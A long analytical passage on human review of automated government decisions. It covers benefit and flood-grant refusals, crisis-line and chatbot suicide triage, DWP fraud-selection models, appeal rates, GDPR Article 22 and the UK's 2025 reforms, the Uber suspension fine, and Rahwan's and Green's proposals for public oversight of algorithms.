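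A vulnerability flag sends a case to a person because an error would do unusual harm. For this to work, the agency has to learn that someone is vulnerable, record it and get the record to the sorting software. People with the most to lose may be the least likely to disclose a mental illness or violence at home to the office that controls their money. A family might also become vulnerable after it applies, for instance if its savings run out in the second week. The agency could partly avoid these problems by using facts it already holds, such as an address in an emergency shelter, and by letting people report changes by phone.

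### A thousand hours of refusals

Even a sensible rule can select more cases than staff can handle. At fifteen minutes each, the 4,000 flood refusals would take 1,000 hours to review. Five officials each reviewing files for six hours a day would need about 33 working days, or nearly seven weeks.

The order of review therefore matters a great deal. Suppose one in five of the refused households is in a shelter. Suppose also that the software can pick out 1,000 refusals of which half are wrong, leaving 3,000 of which 10% are wrong, and that likely errors are spread evenly between shelters and elsewhere. If officials decide every file correctly, wrongly refused households wait this long on average:

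| Order of review | In shelters (working days) | Elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Shelters first | 3.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Likely errors first | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Shelters first, with likely errors first within each group | 2.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |

Reviewing cases in order of arrival favours families who had a working phone on the day applications opened, even though it seems fair. Reviewing families in shelters first shifts the waiting to families better able to bear it, but doesn't reduce the average wait. Reviewing likely errors first reduces the average wait the most, but leaves wrongly refused families in shelters waiting two weeks.

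An agency can combine the two considerations. Let p be the chance that a refusal is wrong, h the harm of each day's wait if it is, and t the time the review takes. For any two neighbouring files in the queue, reviewing A first delays B by A's review time, at an expected cost of p_B·h_B·t_A. Reviewing B first costs p_A·h_A·t_B. File A should therefore go first if

p_A·h_A / t_A > p_B·h_B / t_B

When two cases take the same time to review, a family in a shelter with a 10% chance of a wrongful refusal goes ahead of a family elsewhere with a 50% chance only if a day's wait is more than five times as bad for the family in the shelter. Someone has to choose that number, and the choice is mostly a value judgment.

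If new refusals keep arriving, a strict ranking can leave some families waiting indefinitely. With 130 new files a day and capacity for 120, the backlog grows by ten a day, all from the bottom of the ranking. The software ranked these refusals low because it scored them as unlikely to be errors, but some may still be wrong. The agency could reserve 12 reviews a day for the oldest files, and a few more for files picked at random to test whether the ranking works.

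Provisional payments make the wait less harmful. Paying every refused household $20 for each working day until its review, with reviews done in order of arrival, would cost about $1.3 million, and four-fifths of that would go to households that turn out not to qualify. Paying only the households in shelters, and reviewing them first, would cost about $53,000. About $43,000 of that would go to people who did not qualify but were living in a shelter, which is a defensible use of relief money. The agency should promise not to reclaim the payments, or some families will be afraid to spend them.

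The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has accepted a similar principle for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department used to suspend payments while officials checked claims that an algorithm had flagged. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that a senior official told MPs the department had stopped doing this after feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

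### Crisis lines, social platforms and chatbots

At a crisis line, a wait of twenty minutes can be too long. The counselling system that Rahwan describes helps a counsellor who is already in a conversation. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, also uses software before a counsellor joins, to scan people's opening messages and move those who seem to be at greatest risk to the front of the queue. The charity found that people who mentioned ibuprofen were more likely to need emergency help than people who used the word "suicide", perhaps because naming a drug suggests that they have it to hand.

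A handwritten list of alarming words would probably have missed that. But software that relies on the first message will also miss a person who opens with "hey, can't sleep" and would have mentioned the pills three messages later. That person waits behind others and may give up. The charity's records would then show an abandoned conversation, with no sign that it was an emergency. Setting a maximum wait for everyone would limit the damage. So would automatically asking each person whether they are in immediate danger and ranking them again after they reply.

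People who post on a social platform may not have asked for help, unlike people who text a crisis line. In 2017, Facebook began using software to detect posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. Staff reviewed what it flagged and could contact emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure does not measure how many of them were in danger, or how many people in danger the software missed.

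Because acute danger is rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags people who are safe. For example, a platform might have a million users, of whom 1,000 are in acute danger. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 8% of alerts would be correct. If reviewers then kept 90% of the correct alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 810 correct and about 500 false alerts would remain. Review would raise the share of correct alerts to 62%, but it would also dismiss 90 people in danger, in addition to the 100 the detector missed.

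How sure the provider should be depends on what it plans to do. Let B be the net benefit of acting when someone is in danger and H the harm of acting when they are not. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of danger, p, satisfies

p > H / (H + B)

Showing someone a helpline number does little harm. If the benefit to a person in danger is 99 times the harm to one who is safe, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify showing it, and the provider needs no human reviewer. A police visit can frighten or injure someone, expose a secret and stop them from ever mentioning suicide again. If the benefit of a visit is only four times the harm, the provider should be at least 20% sure that the person is in danger. With the imaginary detector, it would reach that level only after human review. A visit can also go badly for someone who is in danger, which lowers the benefit, B, and further raises the probability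 required.

Chatbot providers face this problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would have required about 6,700 reviewers working 30 hours a week, not counting the time needed to find and review users whose signs were less explicit.

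OpenAI set different rules for adults and teenagers. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In September it introduced parental controls that let trained staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account and alert the parents. It also said it would contact the authorities if a teenager was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents.

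Alerting parents seems right for many teenagers, but it could further endanger a teenager who has told the chatbot about violence at home. Reviewers therefore need to see enough of the conversation to notice such a disclosure, which further reduces privacy. Adults who name a trusted contact in advance avoid part of the problem because they have chosen who will hear about a crisis. This does not protect people who have nobody to name, and they may be among those most at risk. Any of these measures may also lead users to hide what they are feeling, and no detector can count the cases missed as a result.

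### Choosing whom to check for fraud

Unlike families affected by a flood, who want an official to open their file, most benefit claimants would rather not be selected for a fraud check. Anyone the software selects has to find documents and may worry about losing their income, even if the official finds nothing wrong.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to sort requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments for people who have just claimed. According to the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model sends high-risk requests to an official, and only a person can decline a request. The software can approve the others automatically. A random sample of low-risk requests also goes to officials, who are not told the risk rating or that a model made the referral. This is good design because it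 gives officials less reason to assume guilt and lets the department look for fraud that the model missed.

DWP found that the model was 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraud. But DWP counts a referral as correct if the official declined the request, so an official's mistake can make the model look right. The direct savings were also modest, at less than £5 million in three years from about 7,000 rejected requests, according to a letter to MPs from the department's top official, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The department pays about 1.4 million advances a year.

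The checks affect some groups more than others. Compared with people aged 35 to 44, those aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged, but their flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. People without UK nationality were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, and their flags were correct about equally often. The department noted the equal accuracy, but non-UK nationals were still more than twice as likely to have a request delayed for a check and then approved. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, received assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but other information that differs between the groups could produce the same result.

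The department's test of fairness can also be too lenient. Under this test, the result for couples counts as good because they were less likely than single people to be flagged (0.83 times) and their flags were less likely to be correct (0.24 times). But if half of the flags on single people were correct, only 12% of the flags on couples were, and couples were nearly one and a half times as likely to have a legitimate request held up. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about unfair treatment, but said it would retrain the model because of the disparities by age and nationality. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

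For legitimate requests that the model flagged, the median delay was one day. That is short, but the median doesn't show how long the longest delays were, and someone asking for an advance may have no money for food that evening.

DWP is now testing a model that could affect many more people. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reports that the model identifies existing claims for Targeted Case Review, a check on whether a claim is correct. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, but choosing whom to review is also a decision about a person, and the model makes or at least shapes it.

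On 9 October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals had proved correct, and how the results differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the live test, since a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, but an MP could easily have concluded that AI had no part in choosing whom to check.

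There is a case for better selection. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records 923,630 reviews in the year to March 2025, of which 20% found an incorrect claim. About 736,000 found nothing wrong. If a model raised the share of reviews that find an incorrect claim to 30%, DWP could find the same number of incorrect claims with almost 300,000 fewer reviews. The share has been falling, from 32% in the scheme's first year. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the 20% was below what DWP had expected.

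The benefit to claimants depends on DWP doing fewer reviews, when it could instead do the same number and find more errors. It also depends on which errors the model is trained to predict. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that overpayments made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26. Across all benefits, claimants also missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes, such as not reporting a change that would have entitled them to more. Reviewers record underpayments when they find them, but a model trained only to predict overpayments will not select those claimants for review.

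If the model learns from past reviews, it will have little data on the kinds of claim that staff seldom selected. The live test should therefore include a random group of claims, as the advances model does, and count underpayments, overpayments and reviews that find neither, separately for each group of claimants. It should also measure how the reviews affect people. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) began to study this by interviewing 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme. They expect the scheme to reach millions of people.

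A disabled woman says her life was "destroyed" when her claim was repeatedly reviewed, even though DWP knew of her history of suicidal thoughts, according to Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026). A vulnerability flag that only sits in her file does little to help her, whether or not software picked her claim. The flag could instead mean that an official must approve any further review, check whether the last one already answered the question, and phone her before sending a letter.

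## Human review on request after the decision

Under sorting rules, officials do not read many of the automated decisions. Review on request lets the person affected ask an official to look at one of them, and it suits agencies because staff open only disputed files. The person affected may also know something the system did not. The flood agency's caravan families, for example, know that they had a home before the flood. But review on request requires people to find the error and prove it themselves.

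### From refusal to redress

A family has to learn that a computer made the decision, understand the decision, object in time, reach a reviewer with the power to change it, and obtain redress. Suppose that 10% of the 800 wrongly refused flood households appeal and that 70% of those appeals succeed. The agency would then correct 56 refusals and leave 744 in place. The table splits these two assumed rates into steps, and the shares for each step are also invented.

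| Step | Share who get through (assumed) | Households left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | | 800 |
| Learn that a computer decided and that they can object | 60% | 480 |
| Understand the refusal well enough to dispute it | 50% | 240 |
| Object in time | One in three | 80 |
| Reach a reviewer with the power to change the decision | Seven in eight | 70 |
| Obtain a reversal and the grant | Four in five | 56 |

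Even perfect reviewers would correct just 80 refusals instead of 56, because only 80 families appeal. If the agency doubled the share of families who appeal, the current reviewers would correct 112.

Some people don't request a human review because they don't know they have a right to one. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, reported in 2026 on a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, which found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of this right. A family can dispute a refusal without knowing that software made it, but is then less likely to suspect that an out-of-date database was the cause.

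Others cannot tell what went wrong. "Your application did not meet the criteria" gives a caravan family nothing to dispute, whereas "we found no property record for your address" tells it which document to send. In draft guidance, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the UK data protection regulator asks for this second kind of explanation, specific to the person, and says that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.)

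Deadlines also prevent some people from getting a review. Michigan's MiDAS system gave claimants ten days to answer a questionnaire that many never saw. If a time limit runs from the date on the letter, it may expire before anyone in a flooded household collects the post.

A family that objects may reach a reviewer who can only repeat the original check. The ICO therefore wants reviewers to have the authority to change the decision, access to the original facts, and a duty to consider any new evidence.

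Even a successful appeal may not repair the harm. By the time the grant arrives, the family may have borrowed money at a high rate or lost a tenancy. The ICO gives organisations up to a month to act on a request, and two more months if it is complex, so a family sheltering in a school hall could wait there for months.

### How often people appeal

In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), the health policy research organisation KFF studied the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans in the United States, mostly for people over 65. In 2023, these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those appealed. This means insurers overturned about 306,000 denials at least in part,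 while 2.8 million were never appealed.

Appeals are rarer still in plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) found that consumers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. Fewer than one denial in 200 therefore ended in a reversal. The gap between the two programmes may partly reflect who files the appeals, because a doctor waiting to treat a patient has a reason to file one.

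In Great Britain, claimants have recently won about two-thirds of tribunal hearings on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, according to Ministry of Justice statistics. Claimants must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider its decision, and the success rate doesn't include people who give up at that stage.

None of these figures covers automated decisions alone. They show how few people use a right of appeal and how often appeals succeed.

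### Why people in crisis rarely appeal

Few people appeal even when they have a good chance of success, and the burden of appealing may help explain why. *Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) divides the costs of dealing with the state into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. A family displaced by a flood has to find out that a review exists, replace the papers it lost, and explain itself again to an office that has already turned it down. The parents have to do this work while they are also looking for somewhere to live, and any gain is months away.

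Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, argue that poverty, illness and old age can reduce the mental resources people need to plan, remember and persist with paperwork. The circumstances that leave someone needing help can also make it harder to claim. An agency that treats silence as acceptance of its decision will be wrong about many of these people.

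There is decent evidence against the argument that a demanding procedure filters out weak cases because people with a strong claim will make the effort. Deshpande and Li, in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), studied closures of the US Social Security offices where people could get help with disability applications. The number of disability recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The effects were largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

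Offering help can also get more people to enroll in a program. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), ran an experiment with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. In the group that got no contact, 6% enrolled within nine months. A letter raised this to 11%, and a letter with an offer of help by phone raised it to 18%.

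Both studies concern applications, and an appeal is probably harder because it starts with a refusal. Still, the Pennsylvania result suggests that the flood agency's staff could phone refused households, ask whether the stated reason is right, and file the appeal during the call. More than four in five people in the experiment did not enrol even when offered help, so the agency would still have to check refusals that nobody disputes.

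### A reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict, software that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, had a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. On those figures, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 denials and win about 18. Those results don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

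People who appeal differ from people who do not. They may have stronger cases, more education or a relative who knows the system. The share of appealed refusals that reviewers reverse therefore depends partly on who appeals. In the flood figures, one refusal in five is wrong, and 80 of the wrongly refused families appeal. Suppose reviewers reverse 70% of those refusals and mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct refusals they see. If 20 correctly refused families also appeal, reviewers reverse 57 of 100 refusals (57%). If 400 do, they reverse 76 of 480 (16%), even though the system and the reviewers are just as accurate.

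The reversal rate also depends on how willing reviewers are to admit a mistake, so a low rate does not necessarily mean the original decisions were right. South African grant applicants cited a 99% rejection rate on internal appeals as evidence against the appeals process.

Reversals give a rough minimum for the error rate. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 10% of all their denials, so at least that share was wrong in some respect, except where patients won by sending a document the insurer had not seen. To estimate the full error rate, an agency has to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

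The ICO advises organisations to analyse the results of reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. Even one reversal can be enough to find a fault if the agency then looks for other refusals with the same cause.

### Who pays for the delay

While an appeal is pending, either the claimant or the government has to do without the disputed money. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing, partly because eligibility for that benefit does not depend on financial need.

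Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, has a similar protection. Someone who requests a hearing before a cut takes effect generally keeps their coverage until the hearing decision. If they lose, the state may try to recover the cost of that coverage.

Suppose an agency stops a benefit of $400 a month for 100 people. All of them appeal, the appeals take three months, and 60 people win. If payments stop during the appeal, those 60 each go without $1,200 they are owed while they wait. If payments continue, the agency spends $120,000, of which it owed $72,000 to the 60 who win. The remaining $48,000 goes to the 40 who lose.

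Continuing payment also shifts the pressure to hurry from the person appealing to the agency, because each further month costs the agency $16,000 that it may never get back. When payments stop, a slow appeal costs the agency almost nothing until it has to pay arrears, and the agency saves money when someone gives up.

Continuing payments during a review protects only people who already receive them, so a new applicant for a flood grant would need a provisional payment instead. Some people may also decline this protection for fear of having to repay the money, since nobody can be sure of winning. An agency that wants claimants to use the protection should recover money only from those who deceived it. A short deadline for requesting continued payments is also risky, because a person may not read the letter until payments have stopped.

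### The right to a person in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. EU data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

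An organisation may automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely on a law instead, and that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

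Dutch law lifts the prohibition on fully automated decisions for government decisions that do not rely on profiling (using personal data to assess or predict something about someone), but leaves the safeguards to each agency. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a letter of advice to the government, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) wrote that this provision is not valid legislation on its own. General administrative law can often provide the missing safeguards if agencies apply it well. For vulnerable groups, the authority recommends extra safeguards, such as adequate access to the agency.

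In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted this, companies could easily have avoided Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another formally make the decision. An applicant could then have been stuck between a lender that cannot explain the score and an agency that has no duty to.

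The ruling could matter well beyond credit. If a supplier scored flood households and officials almost always followed the score, the supplier might be making automated decisions, even if every letter carried an official's name. The court did not say how often officials must follow a score to count as relying on it "strongly", so the threshold is open to dispute.

In February 2025, the court strengthened people's right to an explanation. As Rijo reports, organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they claim that this would reveal a trade secret, they must submit the claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

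Selecting someone for a check is a harder case because it does not yet change their legal position. In the Dutch authority's view, the extra time and effort of a light, expected check is normally not a significant effect. Repeated selection can have a significant effect, as can automatically storing or sharing a risk result for other purposes. On this reading, a benefits office may generally use software to choose claims for a person to examine, but a claimant who is selected repeatedly could have a case under Article 22.

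### What counts as meaningful intervention

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person takes a meaningful part before the decision has consequences. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in 2024 that this person has to know how the automated process works and understand how it shapes the final decision. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims without knowing why the model had flagged them could not have met this demanding standard.

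A consultation document, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), says that reviewers should be able to consider facts the algorithm does not take into account, for example that an address field is blank because the person lives at a protected address. If they cannot do this, the decision may still count as solely automated. The document also covers workload, the order in which information appears, and pressure from superiors. In one example, an insurance intermediary tells reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

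The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned in its finished guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (July 2025), that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The guidance consists of questions for organisations to ask themselves, and an organisation can answer them all sensibly and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

### The Uber fine

The Dutch authority enforced the prohibition in August 2026 by fining the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended European drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports a finding of "complete absence of human intervention". According to the authorities, some of the drivers with low ratings lost their accounts permanently. The Dutch authority also found that Uber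 had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes the company as calling the fine disproportionate. Uber said its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It added that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber told Reuters it would appeal, and PPC Land reports that it has.

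The number of drivers is a fair point about scale, but it leaves out those who lost only a few days' income, and the authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. Uber's point about review is more interesting, but the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. A right to complain afterwards is a poor substitute for that check, because a driver who wins a dispute after a week has still lost a week's earnings.

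The case has so far brought the drivers little redress. More than 170 of them complained through a French human rights organisation in 2020. The fine came six years later, and the money does not go to them. A Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a separate claim for compensation. The fine may also be reduced or annulled on appeal. PPC Land cites an analysis from May 2026 which found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge.

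The law may change before courts settle the case. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and to make clear that they may do so even where a person could decide instead. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member governments had agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes.

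### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since moved away from the prohibition. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took full effect on 5 February 2026.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect |
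| 22B | Restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health data |
| 22C | Requires information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| 22D | Lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and add to the safeguards |

According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, the ICO describes this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A flood agency that used only addresses and property records could now automate refusals without relying on one of the old exceptions. If it gave priority to disabled applicants, it would be using health data and would need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or law.

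This shifts work from the agency to the applicant. A prohibition requires the agency to justify automating the decision at all, while a right of challenge requires the family to get through every step in the first table. The change is still defensible for simple decisions, because a family may prefer a grant from a computer today to one from an official in seven weeks. But automating a quick refusal is very different from automating a quick grant, and Article 22C treats them alike.

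According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), whether human involvement is meaningful depends on whether the reviewer can influence the outcome, has the authority to change it, understands the system and considers the relevant facts. A person must review every case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks, designing the system and entering the data do not count. Article 22A also requires anyone judging the involvement to consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

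The ICO distinguishes human involvement before a decision from "human intervention", the review that a person can request afterwards. The new rules do not apply to a decision that had human involvement before it was made. Human intervention is one of the rights they provide for the decisions they do cover, and an agency cannot treat involvement and intervention as substitutes for each other.

The guidance is still a draft from March 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. Ministers could also change the test through regulations, with Parliament's approval, for example by declaring that a certain kind of quick check counts as meaningful.

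### The token reviewer

The EU and UK rules give an agency an incentive to add a person who does very little. If an official clicks "confirm" on every flood refusal, the agency can argue that none of the refusals is solely automated and that it therefore owes the families no special explanation or review. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, called this a "massive loophole" in its comments on the ICO's draft.

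*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world and found that 20 restrict only "solely" automated decisions. Green argues that such policies give governments a false sense of security and shift blame for a bad algorithm onto the junior official who works with it.

Regulators are clear in principle that a token reviewer does not count as human involvement. EU guidelines, which the Dutch authority quotes, warn that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The ICO applied the same idea to recruitment after examining how employers used automated tools. Most employers described the tools as decision support, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that in practice they were making solely automated decisions.

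In the ICO's case study, software rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every application, but reads the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager submitted them and properly read other applications in the same batch. Employers must either give every candidate a real review or provide the Article 22C safeguards.

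That answers EPIC's legal point fairly well, if the final guidance keeps it and courts agree. It is less help to someone who has been refused, because they cannot see whether the official spent ten minutes or two seconds on the file. The ICO wants organisations to record each review, but the records stay with the organisation unless somebody asks for them. An agency that believes its own label has no reason to check them.

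The ICO's statistics have the same weakness. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations class their systems as decision support, and infers that true use is low because people remain involved. Its own findings on recruitment give reason to doubt that inference.

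Enforcement therefore depends heavily on a regulator that investigates. In June 2026, critics threatened the ICO with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of data protection complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the critics compared its new way of sorting complaints to a "digital bin".

The Article 22C safeguards also have a gap that no test for token review can close. As Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, they do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. An official may read the file conscientiously and still miss the error, as reviewers in experiments often did. A family wrongly refused in this way has fewer rights under data protection law than if the computer had acted alone. Other UK law may still help. Officials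 have a general duty to make reasonable inquiries, and people can appeal most benefit refusals to a tribunal, whether a person or a computer made them.

An agency could avoid arguments over how much its officials were involved in a decision by offering an explanation and a review to everyone it refuses. The extra cost would be modest if appeals are as rare as in the insurance figures. A family living in a caravan would then have to show only that it had a home, without first proving that nobody had read its file.

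## Society in the loop: public and community control of the rules

An appeal can establish that a caravan family had a home before the flood, but the reviewer works under the same rules as the software and so cannot change how many wrongful refusals the agency will accept to avoid one wrongful grant. Officials and ministers chose those rules for Robodebt, MiDAS and the South African grant, with little say from the people who depended on the decisions.

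### Rahwan's social contract

According to Rahwan, a human in the loop is enough when everyone agrees on the goal. A pilot overseeing an autopilot, for example, serves a goal that everyone on board shares. A relief fund is different, because a grant to one household may leave less for another. Society has to decide how to trade off values such as security and privacy, and which groups will benefit and which will be worse off.

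The "social contract" in Rahwan's formula comes from Thomas Hobbes and later political philosophers, who held that government is legitimate because it enforces agreements between strangers and so lets them cooperate. Citizens express their expectations through elections, opinion polls, campaign groups and the press, and they can replace the people in charge without running the ministries themselves. Rahwan wants similar channels for algorithms with similar power over people's lives.

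Those channels are hard to build. Lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting moral problems but cannot always state them in a form engineers can use, and engineers cannot always describe what a system does in terms an ethicist could check.

The flood grants show what the translation involves. Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that a wrongful refusal is w times as bad as a wrongful grant, and the software estimates the chance, p, that a household is entitled to help. The expected harm of refusing is w·p and the expected harm of paying is 1 − p, so the agency should refuse only if

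p < 1/(1 + w)

The assembly can set the software's cut-off without looking at any code, by deciding how bad each kind of error is. If it considers wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally bad, the software should refuse households with less than a 50% chance of being entitled. If it considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad, the cut-off falls to 20%.

Auditors can use the same 20% cut-off to check compliance. If the system follows it, fewer than one refusal in five should be wrong. Exactly one in five of the flood system's refusals is wrong, so it is probably refusing some households that the assembly wanted it to pay.

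Choosing w does not settle what counts as fair treatment of different groups. Suppose 1,000 households apply in each of two towns, with 800 entitled in the first and 400 in the second. The software wrongly refuses 10% of the entitled households in both towns and correctly refuses 90% of the others. Entitled households therefore run the same risk of refusal in both towns. But 31% of refusals in the first town are wrong, compared with 7% in the second, so a refusal is much less reliable in the first. The assembly would have to say which of these two error rates it cares about.

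Rahwan compares such choices to speed limits. A government could eliminate road deaths by banning cars, but it looks for a balance that people will accept and adjusts it with experience. Unlike a speed limit, which is one visible number, an algorithm can contain many trade-offs, and these may shift as it learns from new data.

Large surveys are one way to find out what people want. Rahwan and his colleagues built the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident, and had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. The survey showed that people will answer moral questions in a form that a computer can use. But it leaves out most of what a social contract requires, because respondents never agreed to be bound by the results and the survey gives them no way to check how a carmaker uses them.

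### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

Green also wants the public to decide earlier, but his argument starts from the failures of case review. He surveyed 41 policies and sorted them by the main principle each applied to human oversight. They include laws, bills and official guidance, as well as manuals, policies and court cases on American criminal justice risk scores and the Allegheny tool.

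The least demanding kind of oversight policy restricts decisions made "solely" by a computer, as the GDPR does. A second kind emphasises an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding kind requires meaningful human input. Washington State, for example, allows some government uses of facial recognition only if a person meaningfully reviews high-impact decisions. These policies often call for reviewers who understand the tool and do not rely on it too much.

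Governments like policies that require human oversight of automated decisions because they seem to resolve an old dilemma. A welfare officer must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances. Using software for consistency and a human for judgement appears to achieve both. Green found that lawmakers rarely cite evidence that this works. When official documents do refer to research on how people use algorithms, they usually express reservations.

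The first flaw, in his view, is that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and much of the experimental evidence on reviewers supports him.

The second flaw follows from the first. If governments believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, they can justify using a tool that they would otherwise have to reject. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The company kept its method secret. Judges' freedom to disregard the score helped make the tool acceptable, but that freedom gives a defendant little protection if judges can't tell when a score is wrong.

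Green doesn't propose to ban algorithms or to let them run unsupervised. He would replace the general requirement for a human reviewer with "institutional oversight", in two stages:

1. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, the agency must justify it in writing. It has to show that the algorithm suits the decision, respects fundamental rights and is trustworthy. It also needs evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the agency cannot show this, it may not use the algorithm, even with a reviewer.
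2. The agency must publish the justification, and may not start until the public has reviewed and approved it.

The flood agency would have to show that its officials were about eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, or find another arrangement. Promising that an official would check every refusal would no longer be enough.

### Cost, delay and hostile majorities

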